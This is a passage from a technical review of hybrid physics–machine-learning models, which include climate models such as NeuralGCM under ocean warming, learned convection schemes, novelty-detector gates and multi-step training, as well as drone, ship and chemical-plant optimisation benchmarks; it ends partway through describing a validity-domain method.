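A general circulation model (GCM) divides the atmosphere into grid cells, often about 100 kilometres wide. Its **dynamical core** solves the equations for the motion and heat of the air and for how winds carry moisture. Clouds and convection (the rise of warm, moist air, as in a storm) are too small for the grid to represent, so conventional GCMs estimate their average effect on each cell with simplified formulas called parameterizations. These formulas are a major source of error in climate projections, which makes them an obvious place for a learned part.

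NeuralGCM, a hybrid from Google Research, uses a neural network for everything the core leaves out. Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2024), in *Neural general circulation models for weather and climate*, write the model as

$$\frac{\partial X}{\partial t} = \Phi(X) + \Psi(X)$$

The state $X$ holds the winds, temperature, moisture and surface pressure. The core supplies $\Phi$, and the network supplies $\Psi$, which accounts for clouds, radiation, rain and the core's numerical errors. The model is an additive hybrid that corrects a rate of change, like the third form of the reactor model. Kochkov and colleagues trained it by running the hybrid forward for up to five days and comparing the result with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. The network processes each vertical column of air separately, so only the core carries air and heat between columns.

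A dynamical core without sunlight, clouds or rain cannot simulate a climate, so the physics model to compare with in these tests is a conventional GCM with hand-written parameterizations.

### Warming the whole ocean by the same amount

In the standard test, modellers raise the sea surface temperature uniformly, usually by 2 or 4 kelvin (K), and leave carbon dioxide unchanged. In *The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models*, Zhang and Merlis (2025) explain that this is a useful benchmark because it is simple to set up, the atmosphere settles quickly, and physicists understand the main changes well. The equations of motion remain valid in a warmer climate, so the test mainly challenges the learned part. Air can hold 6 to 7 per cent more water vapour for each kelvin of warming, or roughly 30 per cent more at +4 K, which takes the moistest columns of air well outside the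 training range.

Conventional models agree on several responses to warming. The upper part of the tropical troposphere (the lowest layer of the atmosphere) warms more than the surface, because rising air carries more vapour, which releases more heat when it condenses. Land warms more than the ocean. High above the tropics, winds keep temperatures nearly even over land and ocean, but temperature falls faster with height in dry air than in moist air, and warming slows that fall only in moist air. The dry land surface therefore has to warm more to match the same warming aloft. Global rainfall increases by about 3 per cent per kelvin.

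GCMs agree much less about other responses to warming, such as changes in clouds, so a hybrid that differs from a single GCM is not always wrong. A test that uses a GCM as the reference can show that a hybrid matches the GCM, but not that it outperforms it.

### A learned convection scheme that worked in one direction

In an early experiment, O'Gorman and Dwyer (2018), *Using machine learning to parameterize moist convection*, trained a random forest to imitate a conventional convection scheme on a simulated planet covered in water, with no seasons. The inputs were the surface pressure and the temperature and humidity at 21 heights. Because the conventional scheme could also run in a warmer climate, its output there could be used to check the forest's predictions. In the climate it was trained on, the forest worked well inside the GCM and even reproduced extreme rainfall.

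O'Gorman and Dwyer then strengthened the greenhouse effect until the planet was 6.5 K warmer. The forest trained on the cooler climate predicted changes in tropical rainfall that were wrong and much too large. In offline tests on the warm climate, it had no skill within about 25 degrees of the equator. It still conserved energy and never produced negative rainfall, because each of its predictions is an average of training examples that satisfy those constraints, but satisfying them did not help it extrapolate.

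In the reverse experiment, a forest trained only on the warm climate gave good results in both climates. Almost every column of air in the cooler climate has a counterpart nearer the pole in the warm climate, with about the same surface temperature and depth of troposphere. The warm tropics have no counterpart in the cooler climate, because nowhere in it is as hot. O'Gorman and Dwyer estimated where these counterparts end by finding the latitude at which the warm climate's average temperature equals the cooler climate's maximum. This latitude was 19 degrees at the surface and 24 degrees halfway up the atmosphere by pressure, close to where the forest trained on the cooler climate lost its skill.

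Another random forest, trained on the warm climate but only on latitudes beyond 25 degrees, supports this explanation. It predicted convection well in the tropics of the cooler climate but failed in the tropics of the warm one. A new climate therefore requires extrapolation only if it contains columns of air unlike any in the training data. The warming in this experiment was large, and the simulations lacked the seasons and El Niño events that would widen the training range on the real Earth.

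Some learned schemes can't apply what they learn at one latitude to another as freely as the forest can. The forest's inputs did not include location, but Kochkov and colleagues give NeuralGCM's network the latitude and a learned code for each grid point. If air at 40 degrees latitude warms until it resembles today's air at 30 degrees, that combination of air and location is new to the network, much like the reactor's hot, dilute run. This could make extrapolation harder even when the training data include similar air.

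### What NeuralGCM's core preserved

Kochkov and colleagues state that NeuralGCM does not extrapolate to substantially different climates. It did cope with small changes, and its weather forecasts showed no clear loss of accuracy up to five years after the training period. Forecasts from GraphCast, a purely learned model, did lose accuracy over that time. Han, Zhang and colleagues note in *A Decadal Hybrid GCM Simulation Using Deep‐Learning‐Based Cloud and Convection Parameterization* that NeuralGCM gave reasonable responses to +1 and +2 K of warming, but at +4 K its global surface temperature drifted back towards its present-day value. In 2018, Rasp and colleagues tested a network on a water-covered planet, and it also did well at +2 K but made large errors at +4 K.

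Zhang and Merlis compared NeuralGCM at +2 K with two learned models that have no dynamical core. ACE2 predicts the next state of the atmosphere every six hours and enforces conservation of air mass and moisture. NVIDIA's cBottle generates each state directly from the sea surface temperature, without using the previous state. All three were trained on ERA5. The reference was AM4, a conventional GCM. Each model ran for ten years with and without the 2 K warming.

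| Response to a 2 K warmer ocean | AM4 | NeuralGCM | ACE2 | cBottle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra warming over land | Strong | Strong | Mixture of warming and cooling | Too weak |
| Extra warming in the tropical upper troposphere | Strong | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Cooling of the stratosphere | Little or none | Marked | Little or none | Little or none |
| Increase in extreme tropical rain per K | 4.6% | 3.8% | 3.1% | 4.5% |

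NeuralGCM reproduced both temperature patterns that depend on air moving between columns or rising through them. Zhang and Merlis attribute this to its core, which keeps winds and temperatures consistent with each other, though they say differences in training may have contributed. ACE2's conservation rules were not enough to produce the extra warming over land, but ACE2 does produce it when trained on physical simulations of several climates. A core therefore isn't necessary for this response, but it can make up for training data that the historical record lacks.

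Rainfall did not depend on the core in the same way. All the models increased global rainfall by about the expected amount, and NeuralGCM and ACE2, the two learned models with rainfall and evaporation data, also made wet regions wetter and dry regions drier. Zhang and Merlis suggest that the historical record contains the necessary relationships, since today warmer air holds more moisture and moister columns rain more. Some of the agreement came from errors that cancelled. In today's tropics, heavy rain begins once a column contains about 50 millimetres of water. This threshold rose too little in some of the learned models, which adds rain, but rainfall in the moistest columns increased too little in all the learned models.

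The uniform warming also exposed a fault in cBottle. When the whole ocean warmed, cBottle's simulated Earth absorbed more extra sunlight than it lost in extra heat radiation. If the ocean had been free to respond, it would have kept warming without limit. When Zhang and Merlis warmed only patches of ocean, the energy balance responded in the normal, stabilising direction. The training data contain El Niño events, which resemble warm patches, but no year in which every ocean was 2 K warmer.

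### From +1 to +4 K

Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, tested larger warmings with repeated runs, which average out random variation in the weather. Like Zhang and Merlis, they used the model version from *Neural general circulation models for modeling precipitation*, which predicts rainfall and calculates evaporation from conservation of water. They ran 20 one-year simulations at each level of warming and three 36-year simulations at +2 and +4 K. The table gives global averages per kelvin of ocean warming.

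| Model and experiment | Warming of air near the surface (K) | Increase in rainfall |
|---|---|---|
| Seven conventional models, +4 K | 1.05 | 3.4% |
| NeuralGCM, one year, +1 K | 1.01 | 3.8% |
| NeuralGCM, one year, +2 K | 0.94 | 3.8% |
| NeuralGCM, one year, +3 K | 0.89 | 3.8% |
| NeuralGCM, one year, +4 K | 0.89 | 3.7% |
| NeuralGCM, 36 years, +2 K | 0.97 | 4.2% |
| NeuralGCM, 36 years, +4 K | 0.75 | 4.1% |

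In the long runs at +4 K, the air warmed by only 3.0 K, compared with 4.2 K in the conventional models. Chen and colleagues expected some shortfall because NeuralGCM does not simulate how the land surface responds. But that omission applies at every level of warming, and the shortfall was much larger at +4 K than at +2 K. The one-year runs at +4 K came closer to the conventional models. This would fit a gradual drift like the one in the 2024 tests, but the short and long runs also used different sea temperatures. The problem is not visible in rainfall, because its increase per kelvin hardly changed between +2 and +4 K.

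NeuralGCM again reproduced the extra warming in the tropical upper troposphere, but its winds were less reliable. In the conventional models, the jet stream in each hemisphere moves towards the pole by about 0.38 degrees of latitude per kelvin of warming. NeuralGCM's northern jet showed no significant shift, and its southern jet moved 0.64 degrees per kelvin towards the equator. Its tropical circulation also failed to weaken, and Chen and colleagues suspect this is because the learned convection fails in unfamiliar conditions. The core computes the winds, but they depend on where the network heats and cools the air, so a wrong heating pattern produces wrong winds even when the equations of motion are correct.

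### Cooling learned from the historical record

Both studies found that parts of NeuralGCM's simulated stratosphere, the layer above the troposphere, cooled when the ocean was warmer. The real stratosphere has also cooled while the surface warmed, but mainly because carbon dioxide increased and ozone declined. Neither gas changed in these experiments, and the conventional models showed little cooling.

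NeuralGCM's inputs include sea surface temperature but not carbon dioxide or ozone. Over the years covered by its training data, the seas warmed while the stratosphere cooled, so the network could have learned to predict the cooling from sea temperature. Chen and colleagues think it probably did, and that the cooling it simulates is therefore likely to be unphysical. This shortcut would work on historical data, where sea temperatures and carbon dioxide rose together. It fails when an experiment changes one and holds the other fixed, even if sea temperatures stay within the training range.

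The evidence for this explanation is indirect. cBottle also takes sea surface temperature as its input and was trained on the same record, but it showed little or no stratospheric cooling. NeuralGCM's training also constrained the stratosphere poorly. Eleven of its 37 levels lie above the 100-hectopascal level, in or near the stratosphere, but the training loss covered only four stratospheric levels. Retraining NeuralGCM with carbon dioxide and ozone as inputs would test the explanation more directly. Zhang and Merlis note that ACE2 reproduces stratospheric cooling after training on physical simulations in which carbon dioxide varies.

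Chen and colleagues also found that most of the cooling in the tropics came from air that rose too fast and cooled as it expanded, a process that the physics core computes. An engineer who looked only at which component produced the cooling would therefore have blamed the core.

Performance on the recent past would not have predicted these results. Rucker, Baxter and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI Emulator*, compared the models' temperature trends for 1981 to 2014 with ERA5. ACE2 matched the near-surface trends better than NeuralGCM in the tropics and southern mid-latitudes, and came closer than any other model to the observed pattern of warming with height in the northern mid-latitudes. Rucker and colleagues found this surprising because only NeuralGCM has a core. But NeuralGCM's training data covered all of those years and ACE2's covered more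 than half, so this was largely a test within the training range, where a learned model depends less on built-in physics. Both models also matched the observed warming high above the tropics, which conventional GCMs overestimated. The conventional models are therefore an imperfect reference for the response that NeuralGCM reproduced well at +2 K.

### Inputs that keep their range

One way to keep a network's inputs in range in a warmer climate is to choose inputs that change little with warming. At 80 per cent relative humidity, a kilogram of air contains about 17 grams of water vapour at 26 °C and 21 grams at 30 °C. A network that takes the amount of vapour as input has to extrapolate to the warmer air, while one that takes relative humidity receives the same value as before. In 2024 Tom Beucler and colleagues proposed such **climate-invariant inputs**. They replaced the amount of vapour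 with relative humidity, and temperature with a measure of buoyancy, which is how readily air from near the surface would rise through the air above.

Liu and O'Gorman (2025), in *CERA*, compared this approach with an automatic method for finding suitable inputs. CERA works in four steps:

1. An encoder network converts the temperature and water content at each of 30 heights into three numbers.
2. A decoder network has to reconstruct the original values from those numbers, which forces the encoder to retain the information.
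3. A penalty makes two of the three numbers have similar distributions in the present and +4 K climates. The third is free to differ.
4. A predictor network uses only the two matched numbers to estimate the effects of clouds and convection. It trains only on outputs from the present climate.

The total loss is

$$L = (1-\lambda_p-\lambda_E)\,L_{\text{reconstruction}} + \lambda_p\,L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda_E\,\text{EMD}$$

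where the weights $\lambda_p$ and $\lambda_E$ balance the three aims. EMD is the earth mover's distance between the two distributions. For a single number, one sorts the values from each climate, pairs them in order and averages the gaps. For example, the values 1, 2 and 3 in one climate and 2, 3 and 5 in the other give a distance of $(1+1+2)/3$, or about 1.33. Too strong a penalty would make the encoder return nearly the same number for everything, so Liu and O'Gorman used the largest weight that avoided this.

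They tested the methods offline on simulations of a water-covered planet. The scores are $R^2$ values averaged over five outputs.

| Inputs | Present climate | +4 K |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature and water content | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Relative humidity and buoyancy | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Learned by CERA | 0.75 | 0.53 |

The hand-made inputs did not reduce skill in the present climate, and they recovered almost half of the skill lost to warming. CERA did somewhat better on average, but its results varied more between training runs and it lost skill in the air near the tropical surface. In a second comparison, set up to match Beucler and colleagues' original problem, the two methods performed about equally well at +4 K. The ordinary network predicted far too much tropical rainfall at +4 K, the network with hand-made inputs predicted too little, and CERA was closest to the correct amount.

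CERA requires temperature and moisture data from the warmer climate, which a conventional model can supply, but not data on how clouds and convection behave there. It assumes that the matched numbers mean the same thing in both climates. If warming makes strongly buoyant air more common, forcing the distributions to match could cause the predictor to treat some of that air as ordinary. Liu and O'Gorman accept that not every process has a climate-invariant form, and they have not yet tested CERA inside a running climate model.

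### Training on warmer climates, and a success without it

The most direct remedy is to include warm climates in the training data. O'Gorman and Dwyer trained one random forest on samples from both of their climates, keeping the total at 700,000, and it captured the change between them. This removes the need to extrapolate if the training climates cover the one of interest. But warm training data have to come from detailed simulations, and Liu and O'Gorman point out that those simulations are hard to check against observations.

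Han and colleagues showed that a hybrid can succeed at +4 K without any warm training data. They trained a network on one year of present-climate output, about 42 million samples, from their reference model, a GCM with a small, detailed cloud model inside every grid cell. They then replaced the main convection and cloud formulas in CAM5, an ordinary GCM, with the network. This is a serial hybrid because the network supplies terms inside the model's equations. The hybrid ran for ten years at +4 K with realistic continents and did not drift.

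They also compared the hybrid with standard CAM5, which uses conventional physics. The hybrid had no advantage in the +4 K rainfall map, where its typical error was 0.92 millimetres a day, compared with 0.89 for CAM5. On average, surface temperatures over land and ice were 0.54 K too high in the hybrid and 0.92 K too low in CAM5, but the hybrid had larger local errors, up to about 5 K. The hybrid's clearest advantage was in simulating how much heavy rain intensified, which CAM5 greatly underestimated. The hybrid reproduced the extra warming in the upper troposphere and the poleward shift of the southern jet, but overestimated the amount of liquid water in clouds.

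Han and colleagues removed parts of the design to see which mattered. The simulations became unstable in both climates when the network no longer received conditions from the two previous time steps. Without information about radiation and land cover, the +4 K run had 0.65 millimetres a day too much rain on average. Halving the training data mainly increased temperature errors near the poles. They conclude that the network learned the underlying physics, not just statistical relationships. The breadth of the data may also help explain the results, since a real-Earth simulation contains seasons and hot continents that O'Gorman and Dwyer's planet lacked.

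### Choosing a network by its present-day score

A single success does not show how often a similar design would work. Lin, Bhouri and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-testing the coupled behavior of hybrid physics-machine learning climate simulations*, trained 330 networks for each of four sets of inputs, randomly varying the networks' size and training settings. Each network learned from the present climate of a water-covered planet and then ran inside a climate model at +4 K. The last column gives the share of those runs that lasted the full year.

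| Inputs | Completed runs at +4 K |
|---|---|
| Temperature and amount of vapour | 4.5% |
| Temperature and relative humidity | 13% |
| The same, plus north–south wind, ozone and the sun's angle | 23% |
| Temperature and relative humidity, plus heating and moistening one step earlier | 14% |

Using relative humidity roughly tripled the share of completed runs, though most still failed. Adding the extra variables in the third row raised the share further, even though offline predictions at +4 K were worse with them than with relative humidity alone. The networks with the smallest coupled errors used information from the previous step. Lin and colleagues conclude that these changes help but that training on several climates is still necessary. Their networks were simpler than Han and colleagues' and used one earlier step instead of two, so the two results do not contradict each other.

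The stress test also measured whether good performance in the present climate predicts good performance in a warmer one. Among runs that finished in both climates, errors in the present climate accounted for 82 per cent of the variation in temperature error at +4 K and 61 per cent of the variation in humidity error. These figures exclude networks whose simulations stopped early. Much of the relationship came from the networks that took the amount of vapour as an input. These networks did worse than a simple linear regression in offline tests at +4 K, and without them the figures fell to 40 and 25 per cent. A present-day test can therefore help to reject a poor design, but it predicts poorly which of the better networks will work in a warmer climate.

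## Corrections applied step after step in a simulation

In the warming tests, researchers pushed hybrids out of their training range by heating the ocean. A hybrid can also leave that range with no outside change and no optimiser searching for its errors, because each correction affects the network's next input. A small error makes that input slightly unusual, which may lead the network to make a larger error, and this can repeat until the simulation reaches states that appear nowhere in the training data.

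### The same offline error with two outcomes

Let $s$ be the amount by which a quantity, such as the temperature of a room, differs from its normal value. Suppose that in reality $s$ shrinks by a tenth at each step, so $s_{n+1} = 0.9\,s_n$, while the physics model halves it, $s_{n+1} = 0.5\,s_n$. The ideal correction is $0.4s$. The training data are spread evenly from −0.2 to 0.2, and two engineers learn slightly wrong corrections from them:

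$$g_A(s) = 0.4s + 0.02, \qquad g_B(s) = 0.6s$$

Over the training range, each corrected model has an average error of 0.02 per step, compared with 0.04 for the physics alone. In an offline test, the two corrections would therefore look equally good, and both would look clearly better than no correction. The table shows the results when each model runs forward on its own outputs from $s = 0.1$.

| Step | Truth | Physics alone | With correction A | With correction B |
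|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 25 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 1.08 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 11.7 |

Each step multiplies any existing error by the slope of the corrected map, which is the slope of the physics plus the slope of the correction. With A the slope is 0.9, so old errors shrink while each step adds a new error of 0.02, and the total levels off at $0.02/(1-0.9) = 0.2$. With B the slope is 1.1, so every deviation grows by 10 per cent per step, and the run leaves the training range at step 8. The offline test measures the size of the errors but not this slope. By step 10, both corrected models are further from the truth than the uncorrected physics, although both were more accurate than it offline.

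The table assumes that B follows its formula outside the data. If B instead kept its last value of 0.12 there, the run would settle at 0.24.

### A coarse climate model corrected towards a fine one

Kwa, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Machine-learned climate model corrections from a global storm-resolving model*, corrected a climate model with grid cells about 200 kilometres wide. Their reference was one simulated year from a related model with 3-kilometre cells, which can represent storms directly but takes too much computing to run for decades. To get training data, they ran the coarse model while continually pulling it towards the fine one:

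$$y = \frac{x_{\text{fine}} - x}{\tau}$$

Here $x$ is the state of a column of air in the coarse model and $\tau$ is three hours. A correction has to supply the pull $y$ once the coarse model no longer has the fine model to follow. One network learned to predict $y$ for temperature and humidity, and another learned to correct the radiation reaching the ground.

All the corrected simulations ran for the full 360 days. Depending on the random seed used to train the networks, the error in the yearly pattern of land surface temperature fell by 6 to 25 per cent, and the error in land rainfall by 9 to 25 per cent. One version ran for five years and kept a steady seasonal cycle of rainfall. But the corrections also introduced new errors. The air over the tropical ocean's rain belts became too dry, and the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, became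 too weak. The corrected model also produced too little extreme tropical rain, whereas the coarse model had produced too much. Kwa and colleagues judged the new errors in climate and circulation about as large as the old ones.

These networks did not correct the winds, so the researchers tried correcting those too. Air temperature errors then grew quickly within the first seven days, and the simulation eventually became unstable. *Improving the predictions of ML-corrected climate models with novelty detection* (Sanford, Clark and colleagues, 2022) reports a run of this kind that crashed after 38 days, when temperatures high above the equator rose sharply.

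The group later traced the instability to a programming error that applied the wind corrections upside down, so the correction for the lowest layer of air went to the highest. Once the order was fixed, the simulations no longer became unstable, and most measures of forecast accuracy three to seven days ahead improved. The crashes therefore do not show that learned wind corrections are inherently unstable. They illustrate a limit of offline tests, which score a network's predictions and cannot detect a fault in how the simulation uses them.

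### Switching the correction off in unfamiliar air

Sanford and colleagues added a **novelty detector**, which judges whether a column of air resembles the training data, and used it as a gate on the correction:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(X) + \eta(x)\,g(x)$$

Here $X$ is the state of the whole atmosphere. The gate $\eta$ is 1 for familiar columns and 0 for unfamiliar ones, where the model runs on physics alone. The simplest detector they tried records the highest and lowest training value at each height and rejects any column that goes beyond one of them. A second, called a one-class support vector machine, compares the column with a selection of training columns $x_i$ and accepts it if

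$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, e^{-\gamma \|x - x_i\|^2} \ge \nu$$

Each term is large when $x$ is close to $x_i$ and almost zero when it is far away. Training sets the weights $\alpha_i$, and the cutoff $\nu$ is the lowest score of any training column. The method needs no examples of unfamiliar air. Gates that faded the correction out gradually performed about as well as the on–off switch.

After fixing the wind error, the group repeated the test with four versions of the correction that differed only in their random initialization. Each simulation lasted a year. The table gives the average errors in the yearly pattern relative to the fine model.

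| Model | Columns with correction off | Temperature at about 12 km (K) | Temperature at about 1.5 km (K) | Rainfall (mm per day) | Water vapour in the column (kg/m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse model alone | – | 2.48 | 2.09 | 1.78 | 2.79 |
| Temperature and humidity corrected | 0% | 2.50 | 1.97 | 1.52 | 3.97 |
| Winds corrected too | 0% | 3.30 | 1.31 | 1.40 | 3.40 |
| The same, with highest–lowest detector | 0.6% | 3.04 | 1.29 | 1.36 | 3.28 |
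| The same, with support vector detector | 21% | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 2.38 |

Without a detector, the full correction made the lower air and the rainfall more accurate than in the uncorrected model, but the upper air and the water vapour less accurate. The support vector detector removed 62 per cent of the upper-air error and kept the gains in the lower air and the rainfall. It mainly helped the worst of the four versions, whose errors fell by up to 60 per cent, while the best version stayed about as accurate as before.

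The highest–lowest detector hardly ever acted, because a column's values can be ordinary at every height but unusual in combination, as in the reactor's hot, dilute run. The choice of inputs also mattered. A support vector detector that used only temperature switched the correction off in 5 per cent of columns and did not prevent a warm drift of 5 to 10 K in the upper air of the worst version.

The feedback also appeared in the number of unfamiliar columns. For about two months, the corrected runs had fewer than the uncorrected coarse model, as intended. The worst version then drifted, and after 16 weeks it had about twice as many as the uncorrected model. Using the detector during the run roughly halved the count.

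### What a gate cannot repair

Where a gate switches the correction off, the model returns to the baseline, including the errors that the correction was meant to remove. The coarse model alone settled into a climate in which the detector flagged about 25 per cent of columns as unfamiliar. A gate would therefore switch the correction off in many of the places where the physics had drifted furthest and correction was most needed. Making the gate stricter can also increase errors. Temperature errors were generally lowest with the correction off in about 20 per cent of columns, and water vapour errors with it off in about 60 per cent.

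A gate also doesn't fix errors inside the training range. Suppose an engineer switches correction B off whenever $s$ is outside the range from −0.2 to 0.2. Starting from 0.1, $s$ climbs to 0.21, the physics halves it to 0.11, and the climb begins again. With the gate, $s$ always stays below 0.22, which is far better than the 11.7 it reaches at step 50 without the gate. But it never settles at zero, although it does in reality and in the physics model alone.

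### Longer runs and softer gates

In *Beyond the Training Data*, Heuer, Beucler and colleagues (2025) replace the conventional convection scheme in the climate model ICON with a neural network that also predicts its own error. The model returns to the conventional scheme when that predicted error is high compared with the network's predicted errors on validation data. In one version, the network has full control when its predicted error is in the lowest 10 per cent of the validation values and none when it is above the 60th percentile. In between, the model mixes the two schemes in proportion.

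In one-year simulations, the error in average rainfall at each latitude was 0.39 millimetres a day for the mixture, 0.49 for the conventional scheme and 0.60 for a network alone. This comparison favours the mixture, because the researchers had picked its settings from many candidates using the same score. Over 20 years, the mixture's advantage over the conventional scheme almost disappeared, with errors of 0.380 and 0.382, while the network's error was 0.459.

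The gate did not make the simulations stable, either. The original schemes failed after 1.5 to 3 years. Heuer and colleagues solved this by adding random noise to the network's inputs during training, which teaches it to respond smoothly to small changes, and accepting a drop of up to 0.2 in its offline $R^2$. Both the mixture and the network alone then ran for 20 years, so the noise probably made them stable. In the one-variable example, adding noise would correspond to discouraging a steep slope.

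A network's estimate of its own error is easy to obtain but may be wrong on unfamiliar inputs. Heuer and colleagues suspect that theirs was overconfident for this reason. A support vector detector is safer on such inputs because its score falls towards zero far from all the training columns. Heuer and colleagues also point out that the gate may give more weight to the conventional scheme in a warmer climate, so the model could make different kinds of errors as the simulated climate changes.

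Other recent work confirms that offline accuracy and stability are only loosely related. *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations* (2026) describes a network for the formation of cloud droplets, ice and rain in ICON. When the network was trained on 200,000 samples, its offline $R^2$ was 0.67 and the simulation became unstable after five days. With 20 million samples, the $R^2$ rose only to 0.74, but the simulation ran for at least ten years. *Crowdsourcing the Frontier* (Lin, 2025) coupled designs inspired by the winners of an offline prediction contest to a climate model. Several equalled or beat the best earlier results on some measures, but instability and inconsistent coupled performance have so far limited the operational use of such schemes.

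### Half a second of drone flight

Climate studies rarely compare physics alone, physics with a learned correction and learning alone on the same task. *Nonlinear System Identification Nano-drone Benchmark* (Busetto, Cereda and colleagues, 2025) compares all three on a real 45-gram drone. Each model received the drone's true state and the speeds of its four propellers, then predicted 50 steps of 0.01 seconds each, using its prediction at each step as input to the next. The learned models trained on three flight patterns, and the test used a fourth. The test flight was faster on average, but its top speed and steepest tilt were close to or within the training range, so it mainly tested a new pattern of motion.

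The physics model calculated thrust from propeller speed. Its formula for turning forces fitted the data badly, so the researchers dropped it and let the simulated drone keep rotating at its initial rate. In the table, the position error is an average over all 50 steps.

| Model | Position error (cm) | Orientation error after 1 step | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change from the initial state | 35.6 | 0.41° | 4.0° | 17.4° |
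| Physics alone | 4.6 | 0.06° | 1.2° | 14.6° |
| Physics with learned correction | 4.7 | 0.15° | 2.2° | 13.2° |
| Feed-forward network alone | 8.1 | 0.13° | 1.9° | 13.0° |
| LSTM alone | 11.9 | 0.38° | 2.1° | 13.3° |

The physics model accounts for nearly all of the hybrid's advantage over the networks in position. Compared with the physics model alone, the hybrid's average velocity error was 2 per cent lower, but its position error was 2 per cent higher and its average orientation error about a fifth higher. Busetto and colleagues still credit the hybrid with the best performance over long horizons.

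The correction more than doubled the orientation error after one step but reduced it slightly after 50, probably because the learned models were trained on whole 50-step runs, in which the later, larger errors count most. Someone who tested only one step would have rejected a correction that helped by the end of the run.

### Training on the model's own predictions

In training over several steps, the hybrid runs on its own outputs and the whole run is scored. Training therefore also optimises the slope of the corrected map. Corrections A and B have the same error after one step from $s = 0.1$, but after ten steps their errors are 0.13 and 0.22, so A would score better over ten steps.

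Such training can fail at the start, when poor predictions feed into later ones and the errors grow too large to learn from. Baier, Boukhers and Staab (2021), in *Hybrid Physics and Deep Learning Model for Interpretable Vehicle State Prediction*, therefore used two phases. The network first learns to correct single steps from true states, then trains on the hybrid's own predictions. They tested this on a simulated patrol ship in wind and waves, predicting 900 steps, or 15 minutes. With a linear baseline, the typical error in the ship's path was 1,674 metres under the usual one-phase training and 273 metres under two-phase training. An LSTM without physics had an error of 290 metres. The two-phase method did better with seven of the eight baselines they tried. The test runs came from the same simulator as the training runs, so these results show a gain in stability over time, not in extrapolation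 to new conditions. On a real quadcopter, the LSTM alone beat all the hybrids.

Baier and colleagues also limited the size of the correction. For the ship, a limit of about 15 per cent of the baseline's usual output range barely reduced accuracy. A limit works without a detector. If the physics damps errors, the limit also restricts how far the correction can push the state. In the one-variable example, where the physics halves $s$ at each step, a correction of at most 0.12 cannot hold $s$ above 0.24. Without damping, even a small correction could push the state further at every step.

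Multi-step training covers only drifts that appear within the training window. NeuralGCM's five-day training runs, for example, were too short to reveal a drift that takes years to develop. Multi-step training also requires a simulator that can calculate how a small change in the network would affect later steps, which many climate models cannot do. *A Framework for Hybrid Physics-AI Coupled Ocean Models* (2025) describes a method that avoids this requirement. Modellers run the hybrid and regularly adjust its state to fit observations, a procedure called data assimilation. Each adjustment estimates the error remaining after the correction, in a state the hybrid itself had reached. Adding the adjustment to the correction's output gives a new training target, and the network can then learn from it offline. Because the method needs observations, it cannot prepare a hybrid for a much warmer climate.

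## Searching for an optimum with a corrected model

In a long simulation, a hybrid model can drift into states where its correction is wrong. Optimisation often reaches such states sooner because it compares many inputs and picks the one with the highest prediction. That prediction may be high because the true value is high or because the model overestimates it, and the model alone can't be used to tell which. Process engineers face this problem in real-time optimisation, where a computer uses an imperfect model to recalculate a plant's most profitable settings every few hours or days.

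### How a search selects favourable errors

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimate will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased. In their simplest example, quoted in the online forum entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. With 100 such options, the average shortfall would be about 2.5. A search over a plant's settings may compare thousands of points, but neighbouring points share much of their error, so they count as fewer independent options.

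The search also tends to end up in regions where the model's errors are large. If the errors are ten times as large outside the training range as inside it, the highest predictions will tend to lie outside it unless the true values there are much lower. A test on randomly chosen inputs doesn't reveal this because it measures the average error, while the search selects an extreme one.

The earlier example, with the true function $2x - 0.3x^2$, the baseline $2x$ and data from $x = 0$ to $x = 2$, shows the effect without randomness. Let $x$ be a plant setting that can go up to 10 and the output be profit. The true profit peaks at $x = 3.33$.

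| Model used for the search | Chosen $x$ | Predicted profit | True profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Baseline alone | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| Correction that stays at its last value | 10 | 18.8 | −10 |
| Correction that continues in a straight line | 10 | 9.2 | −10 |

The straight-line correction reduces the baseline's error at $x = 10$ from 30 to 19.2, but the engineer still chooses the same disastrous setting. The choice depends on where the corrected model's slope reaches zero. The baseline's slope is 2, so the correction's slope would have to reach −2, but the steepest slope in the data is −1.2.

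### Wrong optima inside the training range

Covering the whole search region with data does not remove the problem. In *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima*, Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings (2026) simulated a plant that makes vinyl acetate, an ingredient of paints and glues. Their serial hybrid kept the plant's mass balances and used two small networks for the reaction rates. The training data spanned every setting the search could choose. On withheld data, the hybrid's typical error was about 2 per cent of the average concentration, and 20 versions trained from different random starts made almost identical predictions.

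The plant had one most profitable setting, but searches on the hybrids ended at many different settings. In the worst case, the hybrid's choice lost about 30 per cent of the best possible profit, and a purely learned model's choice lost over 50 per cent. Profit was 7.4 per cent of revenue, so 30 per cent of the profit is about 2 per cent of revenue. An error that looks small in the predictions can therefore be large relative to the quantity the engineer wants to maximise.

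The data and the networks were good enough for the task. Networks of the same size, trained on the true reaction rates, found the right settings with almost no loss of profit, but a real plant rarely measures those rates. Networks trained on concentrations fitted them well but got the rates wrong. Further training on concentrations spoiled even the successful networks, though a lower learning rate reduced the damage. Dake and colleagues also fitted the correct rate formulas to about a four-hundredth of the data, with 1 per cent measurement noise, and lost only 1.3 per cent of the profit. They recommend testing any learned model on a benchmark with a known optimum before using it to run a plant.

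### Keeping the search where the learned parts interpolate

Kahrs and Marquardt, in *Bewertung und iterative Verbesserung von rigoros-empirischen Hybridmodellen*, confine the search to a hybrid's **validity domain**, the set of plant settings for which every learned part receives inputs within its training range. Their method has four steps:

1. For each learned part $h$, collect the inputs that it received in the training data.
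2. Compute the convex hull of those inputs, the smallest convex region that contains them all. For two inputs, this is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points on a plot.
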